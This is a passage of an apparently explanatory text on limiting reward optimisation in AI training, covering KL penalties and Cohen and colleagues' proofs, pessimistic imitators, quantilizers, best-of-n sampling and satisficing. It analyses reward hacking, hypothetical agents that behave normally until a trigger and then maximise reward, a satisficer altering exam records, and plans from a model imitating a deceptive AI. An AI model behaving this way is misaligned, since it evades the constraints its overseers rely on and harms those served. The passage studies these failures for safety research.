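If people can be relied on never to do something, the probability that they do it is zero. A penalty that measured distance from the trusted policy, which is these people's own behaviour, would therefore rule it out. In practice, the penalty measures distance from a model trained to imitate them, and Cohen and colleagues ask how much safety remains with this substitute.

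The designer wants KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, where π is the fine-tuned policy and τ is the trusted one. Training an imitator π₀ makes KL(τ ‖ π₀) small, so the imitator gives a fair probability to whatever the people it imitates do. Fine-tuning then keeps KL(π ‖ π₀) small. But Proposition 1 of the paper shows that, for any ε above zero, both of these divergences can be at most ε while KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite.

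The proof uses a coin example in which the trusted policy never plays heads. The imitator can't rule out heads, so it plays heads 1% of the time, and the fine-tuned policy copies the imitator exactly. The divergence from trusted policy to imitator is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, and the divergence from fine-tuned policy to imitator is zero. But the divergence from fine-tuned policy to trusted policy is infinite, because the fine-tuned policy sometimes plays heads and the trusted policy never does.

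More demonstrations tighten the constraint in this case, but slowly. After n tosses without heads, a standard estimate puts the chance of heads at 1/(n + 2). A policy that always plays heads is therefore 6.9 nats from the imitator after 998 tosses and 13.8 nats away after a million. The extra data helps because every toss repeats the same situation, but an agent that acts in the world will meet situations that its demonstrators never faced.

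### What an open-minded imitator cannot rule out

To study those situations, Cohen and colleagues use an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computer program that predicts the next item in a sequence, and gives each one a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Shorter programs therefore count for more, which is a precise form of Occam's razor. As data arrive, the imitator reweights the programs by Bayes' rule and averages their predictions into a single prediction, written ξ.

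The theory also needs a measure of simplicity. The complexity K of a thing is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An event E is a set of possible histories, such as those in which the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. E is unprecedented if it hasn't happened before.

Suppose trusted people chose the first k actions and an agent now takes over. U is the utility it maximises, v is any value short of the best achievable, and h is the history so far. Theorem 1 is that if an unprecedented event E has just happened, some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

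KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) bits

Here d is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the utility or the length of the agent's life, and Δ denotes the right-hand side. (The printed theorem has Δ/log 2 instead, which is a slightly looser bound than its proof supports.)

The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any program in the mixture. Build a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts that the actions will be those of a near-optimal maximiser of U.
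2. The addition costs at most Δ bits of code, so the second program's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, both programs predict exactly the same things. No amount of data from before E can change the ratio of their weights.
4. The same is true for every program in the mixture, so these altered programs together hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's belief.
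5. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximiser gives it. The logarithm of the ratio never exceeds Δ bits, and neither does the divergence.

Suppose the agent answers email for an office worker. Every reply the worker has sent fits the hypothesis "reply like this worker", but also fits "reply like this worker until the first message dated 2030, then do whatever earns the most reward" equally well. The second hypothesis is less likely because it is longer, but an imitator that considers a wide range of hypotheses can't rule it out.

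If Δ were 100 bits, an ordinary sample from the imitator would almost never show the maximising behaviour, since its share of the imitator's belief would be about 10⁻³⁰. But an optimiser searches for that behaviour, and 100 bits is only 69 nats of divergence. The summarisation policy that wrote garbled complaints about a landlord had diverged by 250 nats. The 69 nats also cover the agent's whole remaining life, so over a million tokens they average 0.00007 nats per token, which would look like no divergence at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to monitor the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

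The terms in Δ can be small. If the utility is the sum of the rewards the agent observes, specifying it takes very little code. The last term is there because the maximiser's program needs a target for its search, and v × ξ(h) supplies one. This number can be tiny, say 2 to the power of minus a million, and still have a short description. Since v can be any value below the optimum, one can choose it to make the product a round number. The constant d covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

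An agent that maximises U within a budget of Δ or more must do at least as well as the policy in the theorem, because that policy is available to it. It can also wait, since imitating its base policy uses none of the budget, and act only when something new happens. Cohen and colleagues assume, without proving it here, that policies close to the maximum are dangerous. If they are, the KL constraint doesn't prevent the danger. A budget well below Δ might be safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, and no program can compute K in general.

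### Why more training data barely helps

The bound doesn't depend on the number of trusted actions, k. Additional data matter only because more of the simple events will already have happened, so the next unprecedented event is more complicated. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life.

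This effect is extremely weak. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity (Proposition 2). The proof needs only events of the form "it is now step T". Such an event is always unprecedented when it happens, and its complexity is roughly that of the number T, which is very low for some very large values of T.

Powers of two show how slowly the safe budget can grow with data. An agent that runs for as long as its demonstrators did will pass at least one power of two. After a trillion steps the next is 2⁴⁰, and specifying it takes little more than specifying the number 40. After a trillion trillion steps the next is 2⁸⁰. Squaring the amount of data has added about one bit to the safe budget, whereas in the coin example it doubled the budget.

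The proposition allows the simple event to lie far in the future, possibly after the agent has stopped running, so it is less worrying for an agent that runs only briefly. But events can be new for reasons other than when they happen. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, have enormous datasets and still keep encountering road conditions that aren't in them.

### Other measures of distance

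The choice of KL divergence doesn't cause these results, and total variation distance, a more obvious measure, does worse. It adds up the changes in probability and ignores ratios, so raising a reply's probability from 0% to 5% counts as much as raising it from 60% to 65%. Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, under a limit on total variation, any action that becomes more likely than it was under the base policy must be an optimal one. Adding probability to any action uses up the same amount of the limit, so the optimiser adds it only where the reward is highest.

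In the frozen lake example, reward maximisation under a limit of five percentage points would move five points from "Ice conditions vary" to the reckless reply and none to the careful one. This would happen even if the base policy were a perfect copy of people who never give the reckless reply. A KL limit would keep the reckless reply at zero in that case. If the reply starts at 1%, light KL pressure mostly favours the careful reply. Other proposals penalise changes in the situations a policy leads to instead of changes in its actions.

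### An imitator that asks for help

If the measure is sound, the fault lies with the imitator, which gives some probability to things the people would never do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed one that errs in the other direction. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. For each action x, the pessimistic imitator then takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives:

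ν_α(x | h) = min over the top set of ν(x | h)

These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

In this invented example α is 0.01, so all three models are in the top set.

| Model of the demonstrator | Weight | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Second | 0.3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
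| Third | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Bayesian average | | 65% | 32% | 3% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

The Bayesian average gives action C a 3% chance, which an optimiser could amplify. The pessimistic imitator rules C out because two plausible models do. Raising α to 0.2 would drop the third model from the set and cut requests for help to 10%, but it would also make it more likely that the true model is dropped by mistake.

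The same rule protects against the programs that behave normally until 2030. A Bayesian average lets them add probability to the maximiser's actions, but when the imitator takes the minimum, a model can only lower an action's probability. If such a program is in the top set in 2030, its predictions differ from those of the other models, and the imitator requests help.

The safety guarantee depends on the true model, μ, staying in the top set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it does so forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of μ. If w is one in a million, setting α to one in a hundred million gives 99%. As long as μ is in the set, the imitator never gives any action more probability than the demonstrator does, so

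KL(π ‖ ν_α) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

for every policy π. This gives Theorem 4 of Cohen and colleagues: any policy within a budget b of the pessimistic imitator is also within b of the demonstrator. It is the guarantee that the coin example showed to be missing for ordinary imitators. Anything the demonstrator would never do has zero probability under the imitator, and so under every policy at a finite divergence from it. They summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

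"Never" has to be taken literally. Suppose the demonstrator would cause some disaster one time in a billion. A budget of 2 nats, measured directly from the demonstrator, lets a policy raise that probability to about 11%. The theorem makes the constraint as good as one based on the real people, but even that constraint has the weakness illustrated by the one-in-a-million reply.

### How often it asks, and what it costs

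An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and save nobody any work. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, A is the number of available actions and w is again the prior weight of the true model, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

expected sum of θₜ³ over all time ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero, but the total number of requests can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

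They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client quits after seeing strong evidence that the choices reflect someone else's taste. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. The theoretical bound is too loose to predict this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about 10⁵⁰, while the sum it limits could not exceed 32,768 in a run of that length.

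The proofs require the true model to be on the list. The travel agent's was on it by construction, but a real person's wouldn't be. Choosing α also means estimating the prior weight of a model nobody can identify, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they have no general advice for doing that. The full method is intractable, and no large language model works this way. An ensemble of separately trained models could stand in for the top set, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important hypothesis.

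Even in a perfect version, the minimums could all be zero in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation, so designers would have to let the agent decline to act and keep a person on hand for when it did. The constraint also excludes good ideas that no demonstrator would have had. Cohen and colleagues say their approach offers "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but no route to the best possible performance.

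### How much the silent teacher confirms

Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator must assign some probability to things its demonstrators would never do, and that reinforcement learning can amplify that probability. They also argue that policies that come close to the maximum reward are simple, and that an imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour.

The silent teachers support all of these except the claim about maximum reward. Once a teacher had gone silent, staying silent added little KL divergence from Mixtral, and training found and amplified the behaviour within 20 nats. The theorem needs reward maximisers to be simple in general, because "do whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple in itself, and it happened to score well under one particular reward. The teachers also went quiet almost at once, rather than after an unprecedented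 event.

There is also some doubt about whom Mixtral was imitating. The researchers doubt that real teachers would keep answering with nothing, but this is a guess about the training data, which they didn't examine. Web text may well include blank worksheets and empty dialogue templates. If so, the model may have accurately imitated a source that nobody should have trusted, which is a different problem from an imitator being uncertain about what good people would do.

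The most serious objection to the theory is that Solomonoff induction is nothing like a real network, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

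Carefulness is one difference between the ideal and a real network, but Solomonoff induction also ignores running time, which weakens the reply. The maximiser in the proof is short because it can search an immense tree of possible futures with no limit on computation. A network does a fixed amount of computation per token, and the theorem does not imply that it contains a usable maximiser.

A weaker version of the result holds for any language model, without Solomonoff induction. Consider a policy that always opens with a certain sentence and then continues exactly as the base policy would. Its total divergence from the base policy is the negative logarithm of the sentence's probability, however long the continuation is. For a sentence of ten tokens with a typical probability of 5% each, that is about 30 nats. So any behaviour that a short sentence can trigger requires little divergence,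 provided the base model can already perform it. Behaviour with no such trigger can require a great deal. The high-scoring string of gibberish that Kwa and colleagues found, for example, would require far more than any of the budgets here allow. In real models, simple departures from the base policy do seem to require little divergence and complicated ones a lot, as the theory predicts. It is an open question whether seizing control of a reward would count as simple for a future model.

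### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy, but this can no longer be assumed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as typical of RLHF, with a fine-tuned model as the usual reference. Training on rewards that a program can check has largely dropped the penalty.

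*DAPO* (2025), an open system for training models to reason at length, dropped the penalty because, it argued, such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, which leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model does. *Olmo 3* (December 2025) called removing the penalty common practice and reported no overoptimisation or instability from doing so. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the two processors used for training didn't have enough memory for a second copy of the model. These systems are all openly documented, and they don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do.

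Removing the penalty can do harm even when the reward is sound. *APO* (2025) found that models trained without the penalty did better on reasoning tasks but worse on general benchmarks, apparently because they lost some earlier knowledge.

Other developers keep a penalty but update the reference policy during training. *ARMOR* (2026) studies training that measures departure from the best model so far, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an objective, used for the Kimi models, that measures it from the current policy. The tilt builds up with each reset of the reference. If every round reaches its optimum, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. The one-in-a-million reply would have a probability of about seven in a million after the first round and 99.8% after the tenth. This kind of penalty steadies training but does not limit how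 far the policy ends up from where it started.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the last stage of training minimises the KL divergence from the new model to more than ten specialist models, which were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. The formula is familiar, but here it pulls the model towards policies that have already been optimised, so the model is trained to copy any exploit a specialist has learned.

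The ordinary KL penalty may not prevent much reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every setting. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty helped about as much as stopping early. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy.

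Without a penalty, a policy stays near its base mostly because rare replies become more likely only slowly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in its theoretical model that unpenalised training settles on whichever successful strategies were most likely to begin with. This favours familiar behaviour as long as it earns full reward, but if an exploit earns more, the slow start only delays the policy's shift towards it.

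## Choosing among good options instead of taking the best

A KL budget limits only how far a policy departs from its base policy overall, so a budget of 2 nats can be enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster to 11%. An alternative is to cap the increase in each action's probability separately. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that does this, called a quantilizer, in 2015, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. MIRI described it as a compromise between imitating people and maximising expected reward.

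### A cap on every action

A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy. A 0.01-quantilizer, for instance, picks from the top 1%. If q is 1, the agent simply copies the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it approaches the highest-scoring action that the base policy could ever take. Within the top slice, actions keep their relative probabilities:

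Q(a) = π₀(a) / q

Actions below the slice get a probability of zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) c(a)

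so the expected hidden cost rises at most 1/q-fold. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 100,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000. The derivation doesn't use the proxy reward at all, so the bound holds however wrong the proxy is.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is at most log(1/q), so with q = 0.135 it stays within about 2 nats. If a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy, this quantilizer can raise that chance to at most about 7 in a billion.

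In the frozen lake example, a 0.5-quantilizer gives the reckless reply 2% of the time and the careful one 98% of the time. The average true value rises from 5.87 to 7.64, whereas the best KL penalty reaches only about 6.2 because it always favours the reckless reply over the careful one. But q has to be large enough. A 0.01-quantilizer gives the reckless reply every time, since that reply makes up the entire top 1%.

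### The best guarantee against unknown costs

Suppose the designer knows only that the base policy's expected hidden cost is at most k. The quantilizer's true value is then at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. Taylor proved that no other policy has a higher average proxy reward without also having a higher worst-case hidden cost.

First, if a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, all of the hidden cost might lie in that action, and the policy's expected cost would then exceed k/q. A designer who wants to keep expected cost within k/q for every possible hidden cost must therefore cap each action at 1/q times its base probability. Second, to earn the most proxy reward under this cap, the designer raises the probability of the best action to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which produces a quantilizer.

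The table below assumes that proxy scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that k is 0.05.

| q | Average proxy reward | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The best setting here is close to 0.1, but a designer can't find it without estimating k, the harm from things nobody thought to measure.

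The theorem also assumes that everything the proxy leaves out is harmful. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. Suppose half of a doctor's usual prescriptions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm. The doctor's average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer whose proxy favours the harmful half averages −100. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, the best guarantee comes from either full maximisation or pure imitation, depending on the numbers, and never from anything in between.

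Many ordinary tasks fit Taylor's assumption reasonably well, since people who write a reward usually remember the benefits they want and forget some of the side effects. The assumption is less plausible for decisions with large, unpredictable consequences. According to MIRI, quantilizers are known to be weak in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

### A thousand decisions

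Quantilizers also give less protection when they make many decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, a base policy with a disaster rate of one in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster. If a 0.01-quantilizer makes each decision separately, that chance can be as high as 63%, and the expected number of disasters can reach one. The guarantee still holds, but it allows a disaster to be more likely than not.

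A designer could instead treat the 1,000 decisions as one plan and choose from the top tenth of plans. The total risk is then at most ten times 1%, or 10%, but this loses nearly all the benefit. If the scores of separate decisions are independent and follow the same bell curve as before, the top tenth of plans score about 55 in total, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer making each decision separately would score about 1,755.

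Quantilizing each decision separately also allows harm that no single decision causes. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share each minute, with even odds under the base policy, and one pattern of 20 trades would trigger a crash. The base policy produces that pattern about once in a million attempts. If the proxy happens to favour each trade in the pattern, a 0.5-quantilizer produces it every time, even though it makes no single trade more than twice as likely.

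This can't happen if the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its steps. The total cost is then at most 1/q times what the base policy would have incurred over the same decisions. Vanessa Kosoy developed a version of quantilization for sequences in which an unknown penalty at each step replaces the general unknown cost. When later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the best policy of this kind needs information only about the current situation, not how it arose. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds this policy in polynomial time, so computing it isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. This version assumes that costs add up across steps, which excludes patterns like the one in the trading example.

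### Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap

The research organisation Forethought considers how to train a quantilizer an open problem, but best-of-n sampling comes close to being one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls the method perhaps the most widely used way of aligning a model's outputs without further training. Best-of-n can only return a reply it has drawn, and the probability of drawing a given reply at least once in n attempts is at most n times the reply's base probability. Expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times its base value, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

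For the same cap, the quantilizer scores slightly higher on average than best-of-n. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 replies averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while a random reply from the top 1% averages 2.67. Best-of-n averages less because sometimes none of its samples is in the top 1%, so it has to return a lower-scoring reply.

Gao and colleagues used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is an upper bound, not the exact value as commonly claimed. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Even if best-of-n always returns the better one, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so rare that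 n draws are unlikely to include a repeat, as with long replies and moderate n. At n = 100 it gives 3.6 nats.

The cap doesn't prevent overoptimisation when n is large. These are the results of best-of-n in the frozen lake example:

| n | Share of reckless replies | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.25 | 5.87 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 6.07 | 7.18 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.29 | 6.28 |
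| 100 | 63% | 7.90 | −3.41 |

### Tuning how hard to select

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the best setting in such a table the hacking threshold. They compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

They study two gentler versions of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n replies and then picks reply i at random with a probability proportional to

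e^(λ × score of reply i)

When λ is zero, the choice is uniform, and as λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. The second version, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of replies and keeps the best. For a given KL divergence, its average proxy reward is almost identical to that of the ideal tilted policy from RLHF, with a gap of at most 0.007 nats. A designer can adjust best-of-Poisson without retraining the model.

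Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the setting with the highest average true reward. It needs a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores, so someone has to judge those replies by a better standard than the reward model. In their experiments, tuning this way avoided the decline that ordinary best-of-n showed at large n.

The search is simple if the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that this holds for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some such rewards. Suppose replies below the 90th percentile of proxy score are worth 1, those from there to the 99.9th are worth 0, and those above are worth 1 again, except that the top one in a million are worth 0. The best-of-n average then falls from 0.90 at n = 1 to 0.05 at n = 50, rises to 0.99 at n = 5,000, and falls to almost nothing at n = 10 million. The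 theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, as in the usual picture of overoptimisation.

Designers may not have true scores. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers a less demanding method called "chill optimization". In Neth's description, people optimise a proxy for as long as things seem to be getting better, stop when they get worse, and look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true value is going up or down. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. The method can also stop too soon, as it would in the example with four percentile ranges, where the decline begins immediately and the best result comes much later.

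Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead judge a method by its win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that its replies win, because developers train and evaluate reward models on such comparisons. Ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking under this measure, but they propose a variant that provably eliminates this hacking and remains statistically optimal. However, a win rate ignores the size of each loss. A policy that is slightly better 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time still wins 99% of its comparisons, so the proof does not bound expected harm.

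### Tests on false rewards and human demonstrations

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The paper's quantilizing agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

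Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and at most m of the N states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least (1 − δ)N states reach the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most m/((1 − δ)N), and every other state in the selection is truly worth at least δ. The best threshold is 1 − √(m/N), and it guarantees an average true reward of

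(1 − √(m/N))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.94. An agent that maximises observed reward can end up with almost nothing under the same assumptions.

They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four others had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and its softmax version chooses actions at random, with a higher probability for those with higher estimated reward.

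| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

An even choice between the corrupt tile and the good ones would give 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72, and most of the quantilizers did about as well as that. The results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that settles on the wrong tile stays there.

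The softmax agent also chose at random, but it did badly because it randomised over actions. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, a random action nearly always leads there too. A quantilizer that picks between the two destinations has an even chance of avoiding that state. A poor choice of what to randomise over can therefore remove the benefit.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, the quantilizer imitated only the human demonstrations that scored highest on a deliberately flawed proxy. In one task, a car had to climb out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could gain points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that the true reward penalised.

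Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than an imitator of all the demonstrations, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey had expected the best results in pinball, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. The pinball results may have fallen short partly because there were only 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four games.

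### A safe base policy and a competitive one

The bound limits harm only to the extent that the base policy is safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, considers using a language model as the base, with a prompt asking for the plan of a good person trying to accomplish some task. The model might instead write as someone who only thinks they are good. Asking for an exceptionally capable person makes the answers more useful but also more dangerous, and so does lowering q. According to the essay, at very low q the selected plan might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that is posing as a brilliant scientist.

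A quantilizer tolerates small faults in its base policy better than a KL budget does. In the earlier email-assistant example, the imitator assigned a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ to a maximiser's behaviour. A KL budget of 69 nats could make that behaviour certain, while a 0.01-quantilizer choosing among whole lifetimes of behaviour could raise its probability only to about 10⁻²⁸. But if the base policy misbehaves in 1% of its replies, a 0.01-quantilizer provides no useful guarantee.

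The top slice may also consist mostly of exploits, which is more likely when errors are heavy-tailed. If 2% of replies are exploits that outscore everything else, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks an exploit, while a 0.5-quantilizer does so 4% of the time. Designers can at least check for this by sampling from the slice before deployment. If 1% of the slice is bad, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding a bad reply, provided that whoever reads them would recognise it.

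Everitt and colleagues are optimistic that quantilizing would work in the boat race. Circling earned only about 20% more than ordinary play, so they suggest that a quantilizing boat could accept the lower score and choose among many ways of winning. This seems right if the base policy is human play, since few people would circle in the lagoon.

Another objection is that quantilizing can take a lot of computing power, since picking from the top millionth of replies requires about a million samples for each answer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a developer would probably gain more by using the same computing power for a larger model. One reader replied that developers could train a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeating the search for every answer. If they then quantilize that model, however, the caps multiply (the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth),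 so each round weakens the guarantee relative to the original base policy.

Competition also pushes developers to lower q. A company that quantilizes gives up proxy reward that its rivals may pursue. It can recover some by lowering q, and its scores will improve immediately, while the hidden harms may take much longer to appear. The mathematics doesn't prevent a company from doing this, so the method depends on developers accepting lower scores or on rules that apply to all of them.

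### Satisficing and its loophole

A quantilizer selects actions by their rank among those available, but an agent can also aim for a level of reward. A satisficer, as the term is used for AI systems, accepts any plan whose expected reward reaches a threshold.

A threshold rules out poor plans but not extreme ones. Suppose a school asks an AI system to raise the average exam mark to at least 70. Better teaching might raise it to 72, and altering every record would raise it to 100. Both plans meet the goal, which includes nothing that favours teaching. Building a second system that maximises marks would also meet the goal, and MIRI points out that this may be a very effective way to satisfice.

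A quantilizer is less likely to hand its task over to a maximiser, because people rarely do this and the cap limits how much more often the quantilizer can do it than they do. A satisficer has no base policy to make such a plan unlikely. Its choice depends on how it searches, and if it examines powerful plans first, it will return one of them.

### Keeping expected totals inside a set

An upper limit on the goal would exclude some of those plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for such goals. The designer chooses several quantities to track and specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration set. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €10. The set must be convex, meaning any average of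 two acceptable totals is also acceptable.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Before acting, the agent computes a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. Their expected totals must surround a point in the aspiration set. With two quantities, they form a triangle around it.
2. At each step, the agent chooses one candidate action freely, by any rule the designer likes. It also chooses a candidate in the direction of each reference policy, to compensate if the free choice would lead too far away.
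3. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until the set fits within what the reference policies could still achieve after that action.
4. It assigns probabilities to the candidates so that the average of the shifted sets lies inside the original one. The free choice gets as much probability as this allows.
5. It draws an action, observes the result and carries an adjusted set into the next step.

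Suppose the only quantity is the number of apples and the target is an expected total of 10. After the freely chosen action, the agent could still reach any expected total from 12 to 16, and after a compensating action, any from 4 to 8. The agent takes each action with probability one half, aiming for 12 after the first and 8 after the second, so the expected total is 10.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets a feasible aspiration in expectation, and that its planning time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. They have no proof of how long the search for reference policies takes, but in tests on random environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

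An agent that is free to choose among adequate actions can use safety criteria to decide between them. It could prefer actions close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations from which it could make the world very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these criteria too, since that might bring back the original problem. They suggest using the criteria to weight a random choice, arguing that a random adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

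The guarantee covers only averages, so the apple buyer ends up aiming for 12 or 8 and never for 10. An agent could meet a target of ten doses of a medicine by giving none half the time and twenty the other half. Designers can also ask for low variance, but the basic guarantee doesn't include it. The algorithm also needs an accurate model of the environment, and the agent must be able to observe that environment fully and never return to an earlier situation. Early experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can replace the exact model when the target involves only one quantity.

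This approach has two further limits. With a single quantity, the two reference policies are the ones that maximise and minimise it, so the agent has to work out an extreme plan even if it rarely follows one. The aspiration set also covers only the quantities the designer listed. For example, an upper limit on exam marks would stop the school's system from giving everyone 100, but the system could still reach an average of 72 by altering a few records.

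### Capping the reward

A designer can also keep an ordinary maximiser and change the reward, by replacing the score r with

min(r, C)

where C is the cap. Scores above C then earn nothing extra, which removes the reason to pursue them.

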